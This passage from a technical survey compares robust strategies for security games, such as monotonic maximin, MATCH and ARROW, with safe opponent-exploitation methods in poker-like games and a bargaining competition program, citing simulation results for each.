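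Even within the class, optimising for the guarantee gains little in this game. No strategy can guarantee more than −3.33, because the class includes attackers who choose completely at random, and the best defence against them, guarding target 2 all the time, earns only that much. The SSE coverage already guarantees −3.80 against the same class, and a defender who knew that $\lambda$ was 0.76 could have earned −0.33.

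Jiang and colleagues prove that using the other three properties of regular functions as well would not raise the guarantee, because for any coverage some regular function comes arbitrarily close to the worst response in the class. In their proof, the attacker can adopt a different function for each coverage. A real population presumably has more stable habits, so the method may be more cautious than necessary.

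### How monotonic maximin does in simulations

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated games, scoring each strategy against the worst monotonic attacker. The results below are for games in which the two sides' payoffs were uncorrelated:

| Strategy | 6 targets, 3 guards | 14 targets, 6 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37 | not run |
| Version for the three best targets | not given | −0.48 |
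| Logit, best of several fixed λ | 0.10 | −0.58 |
| SSE | 0.03 | −0.69 |
| MATCH | 0.01 | −0.65 |
| Maximin | −0.03 | −0.61 |

Monotonic maximin had to score highest, because the score is the quantity it maximises. The size of the gaps is more informative, as is how far the other strategies fell short of their predicted values. With 12 targets and six guards, the SSE had an average predicted value of 4.09 but earned −0.05 against the worst monotonic attacker. The logit strategy's predicted value was 0.67, and it earned 0.05. MATCH's low scores are weak evidence of how it would do against people, who are unlikely to be the worst monotonic attackers.

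The exact method is slow because it has to consider the possible orderings of the targets. With ten targets and three guards, it took 446 seconds. Jiang and colleagues therefore relax the condition so that it applies only to comparisons involving the attacker's best few targets. The version for the single best target took 0.19 seconds on the same games and under 2 seconds with 70 targets, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it allows more attacker responses.

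They also added random errors to the attacker's payoffs without telling the defender. Monotonic maximin still had the highest average, but its lead was smaller and largely disappeared as the errors grew. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, found a more serious problem when they combined several kinds of error. In their games with six targets, the attacker's payoffs could be wrong by up to 0.1, the real coverage could differ from the planned coverage by 0.01, and the attacker could misperceive the real coverage by another 0.01. Monotonic maximin's worst-case payoff averaged −0.97, compared with 0.19 for a new method that allowed for all these errors.

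The three-target game suggests why such small errors matter. Monotonic maximin relies on the tie between targets 2 and 3 to make attackers split evenly between them. If target 3 is actually worth slightly more to the attacker, the monotonicity condition allows every attack to go there, and the defender gets −8.81. The method drops the SSE's assumption that ties break in the defender's favour, but it may still create ties and depend on them.

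The new method gives each target a range for how much the attacker might value it. When the bottom of one target's range is no lower than the top of another's, and only then, the method assumes that the first attracts at least as many attacks as the second. Nguyen and colleagues chose the test to match this assumption, so the method's win is unsurprising. The method also took 85 seconds with nine targets when the errors were larger.

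### Protection against small mistakes

A stronger assumption is the near-best response described earlier, in which attackers make only small mistakes. With a margin of $\delta$ points, the defender solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{t:\, U_a(t) > \max_k U_a(k) - \delta} U_d(t).$$

BRASS, an earlier program by Pita and colleagues that amounts to COBRA without anchoring, solves nearly the same problem. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* calls its own version a $\delta$-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper excludes targets exactly $\delta$ worse than the best, because including them can leave the defender with no best strategy, only ones that can always be slightly improved. BRASS avoided this difficulty by making an odd assumption. Its attacker in effect chose against the defender among targets less than $\delta$ worse than the best, but in her favour when targets were exactly $\delta$ worse.

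In the three-target game, the solution for moderate margins gives target 2 a lead of $\delta$ over the other two. The guaranteed value starts at 3.51 and falls by 0.87 for each point of margin, to 0.90 at $\delta = 3$. Once $\delta$ passes about 9.7, the strategy becomes maximin.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* proves that caution has a limited price in any game where the leader can make each of the follower's replies strictly best. Let $\Delta$ be the largest lead that the leader can give to every reply in turn. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta < \Delta$, the guaranteed value is at least

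$$\text{SSE value} - \frac{\delta}{\Delta}.$$

The proof mixes the SSE strategy with a small amount of a strategy that gives the desired reply a large lead. In the three-target game, leaving target 2 unguarded gives that target a lead of 13.3 points, and the defender loses 8 if it is attacked. Each point of lead therefore requires a weight of 1/13.3 on that strategy, which lowers the defender's expected payoff by (3.51 + 8)/13.3, or 0.87.

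The margin covers small mistakes, whatever their cause. If the estimate of each of the attacker's payoffs may be wrong by up to $\alpha$, a perfect best-responder might choose any target within $2\alpha$ of the best, so planning for payoff errors takes the same calculation as planning for carelessness. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) applies similar caution to games with several followers. The outcome the leader prefers may be worse for all the followers than another they could agree on, so the leader plans for the worst equilibrium they might reach.

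Computing the robust strategy, or even approximating it closely, is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. It is much easier in security games where guards can stand anywhere. Nguyen and colleagues report that an existing program for payoff errors solved games with 320 targets in about 0.05 seconds.

The defender's payoff can drop sharply once the attacker's error exceeds the margin. With $\delta = 3$ in the three-target game, targets 1 and 3 are exactly 3 points worse than target 2 for the attacker. If he misjudges them by slightly more than that, the defender gets about −6.2 or −6.6 instead of 0.90. Pita and colleagues designed MATCH partly to avoid this sudden drop.

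The following table compares the strategies so far in the three-target game:

| Strategy | Best response, friendly ties | Logit, λ = 0.76 | SUQR | Worst monotonic attacker | Worst attacker of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 3.51 | −3.80 | −6.05 | −3.80 | −7.47 |
| Margin of 3 points | 0.90 | −0.34 | −2.33 | −3.97 | −6.64 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | −0.79 | −1.01 | −1.62 | −4.10 | −5.93 |
| Monotonic maximin | 1.50 | −3.66 | −6.15 | −3.66 | −8.81 |
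| Maximin | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 |

Monotonic maximin has the best guarantee in the fourth column, but only by 0.14, and it does worse in nearly every other column. MATCH and the margin of 3 points guarantee slightly less but do far better against both models fitted to people. These results come from a single game, whose payoffs make random attackers especially harmful to the defender.

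### Intervals around a fitted model

A designer with some data may trust a fitted model roughly but not exactly. Logit response and SUQR both give each target a positive weight $F_t(x_t)$ and divide it by the total to get the probability of an attack. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* (2016), let each weight lie anywhere between a lower limit $L_t$ and an upper limit $H_t$:

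$$\max_x \; \min_{L_t(x_t) \le F_t \le H_t(x_t)} \frac{\sum_t F_t\, U_d(t)}{\sum_t F_t}.$$

In the worst case, the targets that are bad for the defender have their highest possible weights and the others have their lowest. Suppose that in the three-target game the designer fits logit response with $\lambda = 0.76$, but allows each weight to be between half and twice its predicted size. The odds between two targets can then be wrong by a factor of up to four. The coverage that is best if the model is exactly right earns the defender −0.33 in that case, but −2.09 in the worst case. Moving some coverage from target 2 to the others, so that the three targets have about 0.27, 0.42 and 0.32, raises the worst case to −1.53. The defender then earns −0.79 instead of −0.33 if the model is exactly right.

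SUQR falls just outside these intervals. At the robust coverage, the odds of an attack on target 1 rather than target 2 are about 4.5 times as high under SUQR as under logit. The defender earns −1.57 against SUQR attackers, slightly less than the guarantee but about as much as any strategy can earn against them. So a moderate allowance for error around the wrong model can work well if the right model isn't too far from it.

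Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe turn the problem into a single maximisation and solve it as PASAQ does, using binary search and approximating curves with short straight lines, so the error shrinks in the same way. The quality of the guarantee depends more on the width of the intervals than on this error, and they leave the width to be set from the available data. Setting it is difficult for the same reason as fitting the model, since data from one coverage are little help in predicting behaviour after the guards move.

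### Several models at once

The defender can also hedge by keeping several candidate models and maximising either her average value across them, weighted by how plausible each one is, or her value against the worst of them. This second approach guarantees her at least the worst-case value against any population that mixes the models, because $V(x; q)$ is linear in the attack probabilities.

When the candidate models are logit response with $\lambda = 0.76$ and SUQR, the worst-case strategy in the three-target game is the best strategy against SUQR, with coverage of about 0.27, 0.42 and 0.31. It earns −1.57 against SUQR attackers and −0.76 against logit attackers. Including the logit model doesn't change the strategy, because the strategy earns less against SUQR attackers. This is typical of worst-case planning, where one harmful model can determine the strategy even if it is unlikely. Averaging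 over the models avoids this but gives no guarantee against any particular model.

Both approaches need a lot of data, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Averaging requires an estimate of how common each type of attacker is, and worst-case planning requires accurate parameters for every type. Neither helps much if all the candidate models share the same mistake. For example, a set of logit models with different values of $\lambda$ does not include an attacker who is deterred by guards as strongly as SUQR predicts.

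An ensemble can also be used just to tune the parameters of a robust algorithm, as in *Robust resource allocation in security games and ensemble modeling of adversary behavior* (2015), which then tests the algorithm in security games against people. The behavioural data determine how cautious the strategy should be, and the robust calculation limits the damage if the data are misleading.

### Uncertain payoffs and a fixed model

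Sometimes the designer is fairly confident about how attackers choose but not about what the targets are worth. This is common in wildlife parks, where rangers may have counted animals in only a small part of the area. ARROW, an algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues, assumes that poachers follow SUQR with known weights and that each payoff $P$ lies in a known interval. It minimises the largest possible regret:

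$$\min_x \max_{P} \left[\max_{x'} V(x'; P) - V(x; P)\right].$$

In the earlier two-target example, ARROW covers the targets with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, and its largest regret is 2.20. A defender who instead maximised her worst-case payoff, over all the possible payoffs and both targets, would use about 0.63 and 0.37. That would guarantee her −1.11, while ARROW guarantees only −1.95. But her regret would be 6.7 if the second target were worth 7 to the poacher and the first only 2, with both penalties at their harshest.

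The program starts with a few sample payoffs and finds the coverage with the lowest regret across them. It then searches for the payoffs under which that coverage has the most regret, adds them to the sample, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it can miss the worst case. In simulated parks, ARROW's strategies had significantly lower maximum regret than maximin or a version that assumed perfectly rational poachers. However, the simulated poachers followed SUQR, which favoured ARROW.

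Nguyen and colleagues justify this choice of model with records of 2,352 poaching attacks in Queen Elizabeth National Park. They measured how well each model separated attacked squares from others, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. SUQR scored 0.73 with distance as an extra feature and 0.67 without it. Logit response also scored 0.67. Near-best response did worse than these models at every margin they tried, and perfect rationality did extremely badly. These results are decent evidence for preferring SUQR to its rivals, but SUQR could still be quite inaccurate, and ARROW treats it as exact.

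The regret bound no longer holds if that model is wrong. Suppose the poachers in the two-target example always attack the second target, where their reward is 7 and their penalty is −10. Guarding that target permanently would earn the defender 10, but ARROW's coverage earns 4.05. The regret is 5.95, nearly three times the bound.

### Learning the defender's payoff directly

With enough data, a designer can avoid choosing a response model. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from her coverage. An evolutionary search then repeatedly combines and alters a population of 100 strategies, favouring those with high predicted payoffs. The network needs neither the attacker's payoffs nor a formula for his choices.

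They tested the method on 90 simulated computer-security games with up to 128 targets. The attackers used anchoring, quantal response or prospect theory, and the network had to learn each type of behaviour from 5,000 examples per game. The table gives the defender's average payoff in the games with 128 targets and one time step, where every payoff lies between −1 and 1:

| Attackers | Optimised for perfect best response | Learned from data | Optimised with the correct model |
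|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | −0.397 | −0.372 | −0.369 |
| Quantal response | −0.578 | −0.529 | −0.526 |
| Prospect theory | −0.462 | −0.347 | −0.345 |

The learned strategies came within 0.003 of those that used the correct model. In games with only four targets, all the methods earned nearly the same, so there was little to gain from learning.

The examples were far more informative than real attack records. Each one paired a different random strategy with the exact payoff it would earn. To collect similar data, a police force would have to try 5,000 patrol plans and observe enough attacks under each to estimate that plan's average payoff. The test also used attackers whose behaviour never changed.

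This method has no guarantee either, because the search looks for strategies with high predicted payoffs, and the network may have overestimated those payoffs. With prospect-theory attackers and 128 targets, the network's average error on new random strategies was 0.232, twice the method's improvement over planning for perfect best response. The strategies it found still did well, perhaps because the network overestimated or underestimated most payoffs by similar amounts. Ranking strategies correctly is enough to choose a good one, but a defender who plans her budget around the predicted payoff also needs that prediction to be accurate.

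### Do robust methods contain a hidden model of behaviour?

*Robust resource allocation in security games and ensemble modeling of adversary behavior* argues that robust algorithms, though presented as not modelling the attacker, "implicitly rely on" a weak model of behaviour, which may not match what people do. For example, a margin of 3 points assumes a limit on the size of people's mistakes, and MATCH with $\beta = 1$ treats large mistakes as less of a concern than small ones. Monotonic maximin assumes that people rank targets by expected value.

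The usual defence of a weak assumption is that it is easier to justify than a precise one. Attackers who follow logit response with $\lambda = 0.76$ also satisfy the monotonic condition, but attackers can satisfy the condition without following that model. The condition is also easier to check, since it requires only that the shares of attacks come in the same order as the targets' values.

This defence works only when the weak assumption includes the precise one that the designer would otherwise have used. The monotonic condition includes every logit model but not SUQR, which has predicted people's choices better. People tend to avoid heavily guarded targets, even valuable ones, and this behaviour violates the condition. The condition also allows for attackers who choose at random, although the players in these experiments clearly did better than that. It is therefore both too narrow and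 too broad, and its lack of parameters doesn't reveal either problem.

A better measure of what attackers want may therefore help more than a larger allowance for error. MATCH did better against people when it used SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value. Monotonic maximin could also use the weighted sum, because its worst-case calculation requires only the order in which attackers rank the targets. But the designer would then have to know the relative sizes of SUQR's weights, which differed between the online players and the intelligence experts.

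## How do game-playing programs exploit opponents while limiting the cost of being wrong?

In the three-target game, playing maximin against a perfect best-responder lowered the defender's payoff by nearly 8 points. But in a two-player zero-sum game, such as poker between two people, the cautious maximin strategy loses nothing against a perfect opponent. It is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that when both sides play one, neither can gain by changing. It guarantees the value of the game, which is the average payoff when both sides play perfectly.

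But an equilibrium strategy often wins little from weak players. To win more, a program has to depart from equilibrium, which usually gives a good opponent a weakness to exploit. A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below the value of the game against its worst-case opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, choosing each move a third of the time averages 0 against anyone. Suppose a program's model has the opponent playing rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. Always playing paper would then win 40% of games and lose 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per game. But if the opponent always plays scissors, the program loses 1 point per game. If these were the only two possibilities, the program would need to be more than about 91% sure of its model for always playing paper to be worthwhile.

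There are choices in between. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed setting a limit on exploitability and playing whatever earns the most against the model within that limit. In this example:

| Limit on exploitability | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain per game if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.067 |
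| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

The middle strategy carries a third of the risk of always playing paper and keeps two-thirds of the gain. It still plays rock a third of the time, and rock beats scissors, the obvious reply to too much paper. A cruder compromise is to play the equilibrium strategy two-thirds of the time and paper the rest. This is just as exploitable but gains only 0.033.

In some games, a player can't gain more from exploiting an opponent without becoming proportionally more exploitable herself. This happens in the coin-matching game when a player leans towards heads. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) describes this trade-off in terms of regret. A player's maximum regret if her belief is right and her maximum regret if it is wrong always add up to 2. If she trusts her belief completely, she has no regret if it is right and up to 2 if it is wrong, while if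 she tosses a fair coin, she risks a regret of up to 1 in either case.

### Restricted Nash response

McCracken and Bowling's method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found an indirect way to get the same kind of strategy in poker. They solved a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play the best reply to the program's strategy. The program can't tell which the opponent is doing in a given hand. The program's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response, and it ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy at $p = 0$ to a best response to the model at $p = 1$.

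Write $u(\sigma, m)$ for what strategy $\sigma$ earns against the model $m$, $v$ for the value of the game, and $\text{ex}(\sigma)$ for exploitability. A free opponent holds the program to $v - \text{ex}(\sigma)$, so the program maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma, m) + (1-p)\,[v - \text{ex}(\sigma)].$$

No strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model, because such a strategy would also score higher in this formula. Johanson and colleagues prove this. Every restricted Nash response is therefore a best response under some cap on exploitability, although the designer chooses $p$ and finds out the cap only afterwards.

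A small change in $p$ can change the cap abruptly. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any $p$ below 0.83 gives the equilibrium strategy, because the free opponent can completely offset the tendency by playing less rock. Between 0.83 and 0.95, the result is the strategy in the middle row of the table, and above 0.95 it is to always play paper.

Larger games have many more strategies between the extremes. Johanson and colleagues plotted how much strategies won against the modelled opponent and how exploitable they were. Winnings rose steeply with exploitability at first and then flattened out, so a program near the flat end can remove most of its exploitability by giving up a little profit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a similar curve in a toy poker game. Against one opponent, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

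### What happened in poker

Johanson and colleagues worked with two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has almost $10^{18}$ game states. They merged similar hands to get a version with about 6 billion states, small enough for their software to solve. Scores are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 on that scale.

They modelled seven poker programs, usually from 5 million hands each. For each program, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100. They then played these counter-strategies in the full game against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. Each cell below shows the result against the modelled program before the slash and the average against the other seven after it.

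| Program modelled | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

The best responses did very well against their intended opponents and badly against almost all others. Every best response designed for another program lost to A60, a failed experiment that the near-equilibrium program beat easily.

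The restricted responses kept a good part of the profit and still won on average against the wrong opponents, though by less than the near-equilibrium program did. The response to A60, for instance, earned 489 more than the near-equilibrium program against A60 and 44 less against the others. It therefore does better overall if at least one opponent in about twelve is A60.

### When the model comes from too little data

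The restricted Nash response theorem concerns winnings against the model, which may differ from winnings against the opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested the method on an overly aggressive poker program that a perfect counter-strategy could beat by 28. When they had watched the program play a million games, raising $p$ produced counter-strategies that won more against the model but eventually did markedly worse against the program itself. When they had watched fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the strategy more exploitable and also less profitable than equilibrium play.

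Using a single $p$ means trusting the model equally everywhere. In poker, a program sees an opponent's first decision in nearly every hand, but it may see some late decisions once or never. Johanson and colleagues had filled these gaps by assuming that the opponent calls.

Data-biased response gives each decision point $I$ its own probability that the opponent follows the model. In one version,

$$P(I) = P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I},$$

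where $n_I$ is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act there and $s$ is a constant. With $s = 1$ and $P_{\max} = 1$, the probability is 0 with no observations, one-half after one, and 90% after nine. Where the program has seen nothing, it plans for the worst. Johanson and Bowling show that this formula is equivalent to planning for the worst of a whole set of prior beliefs about the opponent, where $s$ limits how strong those beliefs can be.

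This version stopped the overfitting, even with $P_{\max} = 1$. Another version gave the model full weight after a single observation and still overfitted, so having too few observations caused harm, as having none did. A third version increased the model's weight steadily over the first ten observations. In tests with 100 or 1,000 games, it added very little profit but also very little risk, as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1.

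The source of the data also mattered. A million games of the aggressive program playing against itself were useless for restricted Nash response, because the program's style kept it out of many situations. Security planners have the same problem when all their recorded attacks happened under a single coverage. Johanson and Bowling got better data by having the program play an opponent that never folds and chooses randomly between calling and raising. Data-biased response could make some use of both kinds of data.

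Even the better method could win at most 28, and luck affects poker results so much that detecting a difference of 10 can take more than a million games. No human will play that many against a program, so a model of one person would deserve little weight at most decision points.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A program with a fixed exploitability of 100 might lose 100 in every hand if the opponent turns out to be good. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how a program can avoid any expected loss over a whole match. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, report that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured this was impossible.

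The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. The program keeps a running total $k$, which starts at 0. If the opponent plays action $a_t$ in round $t$ against the program's mixed strategy $\sigma_t$, then

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v.$$

Here $u$ is the strategy's average payoff against that action, so a lucky draw doesn't count as a gift. In one version, the program plays an equilibrium strategy until $k$ is at least the exploitability of a best response to its model, then switches to that best response. If the opponent starts exploiting the best response, $k$ falls and the program returns to equilibrium play. In poker, the calculation also assumes that the opponent would have done the program as much harm as possible in the situations that didn't come up.

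In rock-paper-scissors, $k$ stays at 0. Even an opponent who always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, so there are no gifts and the program can never safely switch to paper. Suppose the rules also let the opponent pass and forfeit a point. One pass raises $k$ to 1, which is enough to cover a loss in one round of paper. If the opponent then plays scissors, $k$ falls back to 0, and if the opponent plays rock, it rises to 2.

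McCracken and Bowling had earlier used a looser rule, which adds a small extra allowance each round. Because the allowance shrinks over time, the average loss disappears in an infinitely long match, but a short match has no such protection. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a program can exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk" by combining equilibrium play with regret-based learning. A program that accepts no risk at all will earn nothing from someone who always plays rock, so accepting even a tiny risk can matter a lot.

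Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the program's starting strategy, and the program is guaranteed to do no worse than that. This makes gifts more common, because any payoff above the worst case counts as one. A program with a poor starting strategy can therefore risk more, but only because its guarantee is weaker.

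### Opponents whose mistakes depend on the program's strategy

The poker models above describe an opponent who plays the same way whatever the program does. An opponent who follows quantal response is less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it, so the program's strategy affects how often they make mistakes. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, distinguish two solutions. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the strategy that earns the program the most once the opponent has responded to it. BRQR and PASAQ search for this strategy in security games. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the program's strategy is a best response to the opponent's current behaviour, and that behaviour is the quantal response to the program's strategy.

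The difference is easy to miss, because a perfectly rational opponent in a zero-sum game makes the Nash and Stackelberg versions equivalent. With a quantal opponent they can come apart badly. In the following zero-sum game, the numbers are the program's payoffs and the opponent follows logit response with $\lambda = 1$:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Program plays X | 0 | 1 |
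| Program plays Y | −0.5 | 5 |

B is always a mistake for the opponent, and in the ordinary equilibrium the program plays X and the opponent plays A. If the program always plays X, playing B loses the opponent only 1 point, so the opponent does it 27% of the time and the program earns 0.27. If the opponent kept playing B that often, Y would earn 0.98. But the more the program plays Y, the more points the opponent loses by playing B, and the less often the opponent plays it. At the quantal Nash equilibrium, the program plays Y 24% of the time, the opponent plays B only 11% of the time, and X and Y both earn 0.11.

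The program tries to exploit its opponent but earns less than half of what it would have earned with the Nash strategy. It would also lose 0.12 to a perfect opponent. Always playing X is the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium here. Milec and colleagues prove that for every logit response function, there is a game in which the Nash strategy does better. In their experiments, though, quantal Nash strategies usually did better than ordinary Nash strategies against logit opponents.

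They also prove that finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even zero-sum ones. The proof builds a game from a known hard problem: deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. The leader splits the list, the follower tends to choose the group with the smaller total, and the leader receives the total of the chosen group. The leader does best when the totals are equal, so anyone who can solve the game can also tell whether an equal split exists.

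Since the better solution is out of reach in large games, Milec and colleagues adapted restricted Nash response. Their opponent follows quantal response with probability $p$ and best-responds otherwise, and the program adjusts $p$ to earn as much as possible from the quantal opponent. They tried this on a bidding game, Goofspiel, with almost 100 million possible histories:

| Strategy | Gain against the quantal opponent | Exploitability |
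|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The restricted version did slightly better than quantal Nash on both measures, but it was still highly exploitable. It earned 1.2 more than near-equilibrium play if the model was right, but could lose 3.7 more against a perfect opponent. The quantal opponents were also simulated, so these gains don't account for losses from a wrong response model.

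### Is a perfect opponent too harsh a test?

Restricted Nash response protects against an opponent who knows the program's strategy and plays the best reply to it. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider this too conservative when the program is fairly confident in its model of the opponent. A model built from noisy data will be slightly wrong, but that doesn't mean the opponent will play the best reply. Ganzfried and Sun suggest testing the strategy against opponents whose behaviour is close to the model.

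The argument relies on a bound on how much errors in the opponent model can change the program's payoff. Suppose the opponent has $N$ options, no payoff is larger than $M$ in size, and the model's probability for each option is wrong by less than $\delta$. The program's payoff then differs from the predicted one by less than $MN\delta$. In rock-paper-scissors, an error of one percentage point per move changes the payoff by less than 0.03. Always playing paper stays profitable as long as each of the model's probabilities is within five points of the truth, even though no strategy is more exploitable.

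Davis (2015) makes a related criticism, that exploitability does not account for how likely the worst case is and can be a poor predictor of results against actual opponents.

However, Ganzfried and Sun's bound doesn't cover several cases they list in which a model can be badly wrong, such as when the opponent adapts or has played badly on purpose to invite an attack. The bound is also of very little use for large games, because $N$ counts the opponent's complete plans for the whole game, and poker has an astronomical number of those.

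Two of the programs that Johanson and colleagues studied, S1239 and S1399, offer a fair test of a slightly wrong model because they differ only in how long the same software ran. The best response to S1399 won 118 against S1399 and 75 against S1239. It remained profitable against S1239, as Ganzfried and Sun would expect, but won little more than the near-equilibrium program, which won 70. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, so planning for a perfect opponent also helped against a slightly different one. Against S1399 itself, the restricted response won only 6 less than the best response. This is only one pair of programs, but it weakens the case for a milder test.

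### Computing the worst case before playing

Li and Huang's program, from July 2026, measures the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. It starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in broad groups of similar situations. From these counts it computes ranges for the opponent's true frequencies that stay valid however often it checks them. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Its model of the opponent then uses the end of the range nearest to equilibrium, the smallest deviation consistent with the data.

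The program then computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. For each one, it searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and calculates the loss. It plays a response only if this loss is within a budget, usually 0.15 chips per hand. Apart from a small numerical error, the expected loss therefore stays within the budget however wrong the model is.

They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards. Half of the 24 simulated opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the gains are for the final fifth:

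| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until test hands prove a profit, then best-respond | 0.034 | not checked |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

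Li and Huang emphasise that their program earned about six times as much as the first method. The third row is a tougher comparison, because a restricted response with a fixed $p$ earned nearly as much and also happened to stay within the budget. Most of the profit therefore seems to come from the 2007 method. The new check ensures that the program stays within the budget, which a fixed $p$ of 0.7 failed to do in another test.

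The check worked as intended against hostile opponents. One of them showed an obvious weakness, then switched to the best reply once the program tried to exploit it. Against this opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the budget lost 1.25. Unlike Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, though, this one can take risks before it has received any gifts, so a budget of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

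Lack of data limited the program more than the safety requirement did. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. In longer matches with a more sensitive test, it acted against 5 of the 12 slightly deviating opponents after 2,400 hands and 7 after 5,000. In a version with ten cards, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but in situations so rare that the program never confirmed the mistakes and gained nothing. The exact check also requires a game small enough to search completely, which rules out full-size poker for now.

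### A bargaining program with no such guarantee

Bargaining isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree, so no equilibrium strategy guarantees a program the value of the game. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a program that played bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion games against people and other programs in a competition. The program uses formulas from economic theory to choose its moves, a statistical model to estimate what the opponent is like, and a language model to write its messages.

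In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with every round. If a payoff keeps a fraction $\delta_{\text{me}}$ of its worth to the program after a round's delay, and $\delta_{\text{opp}}$ of its worth to the opponent, theory says that the program should claim

$$x^* = \frac{1 - \delta_{\text{opp}}}{1 - \delta_{\text{me}}\,\delta_{\text{opp}}}.$$

In one game, a single offer moved the program's estimate of $\delta_{\text{opp}}$ from 0.819 to 0.92. With $\delta_{\text{me}} = 0.9$, that would cut the program's claim from 69% of the sum to 47%. Opponents who set off such jumps were often just erratic. Arnold made the estimate move more slowly. Against a simulated rational opponent, this reduced the estimate's average error after three consistent offers from 0.053 to 0.023.

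The persuasion game had a problem much like the ties in security games. A seller knows whether each product is good, and a buyer sees only the seller's recommendation. Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth 1 more than its price, and a bad one is worth 2 less. In theory, the seller should recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. Two-thirds of the recommended products are then good, so the buyer's expected gain is zero and the buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing. The theory assumes that the buyer buys and forgets earlier rounds. Real opponents remembered, and could stop buying for the rest of the game after discovering one bluff. Arnold's program now never bluffs in the first three rounds.

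Arnold also ran 13,200 simulated games against 11 types of opponent and reports that performance "falls smoothly" as opponents depart from the theory's assumptions, but the opponent's stubbornness seems to explain the low scores better than distance from the theory does. In bargaining, where 0 is an even split, the median score was 0.478 against a rational opponent, 0.442 against a slightly noisy one and 0.428 against one who acts at random, which is about as far from the theory as one can get. The median was 0.002 against an opponent who never concedes, and the other two types against whom it was close to 0 also held out for extreme terms. In price negotiation, the random opponent was the most profitable of all.

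Modelling the opponent made little difference in these simulations. When Arnold replaced the estimates with fixed assumptions, the average score went from 0.238 to 0.234 in bargaining and from −0.251 to −0.262 in negotiation, but rose from 0.269 to 0.312 in persuasion. Arnold attributes the rise to a deliberately suspicious buyer model, which loses money when sellers are mostly honest. Results from 102 live games give some support for that suspicion. When the program gave distrusted sellers another chance, 4.2% of its purchases were good, compared with 76.3% from sellers it trusted. The program finished 55th of 198 teams.

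## How are strategies tested against opponents they were not built for?

Arnold tried the bargaining program on 11 types of simulated opponent, several of which broke the theory's assumptions. Security researchers similarly take a finished strategy and calculate what the defender would earn against an attacker it was not designed for.

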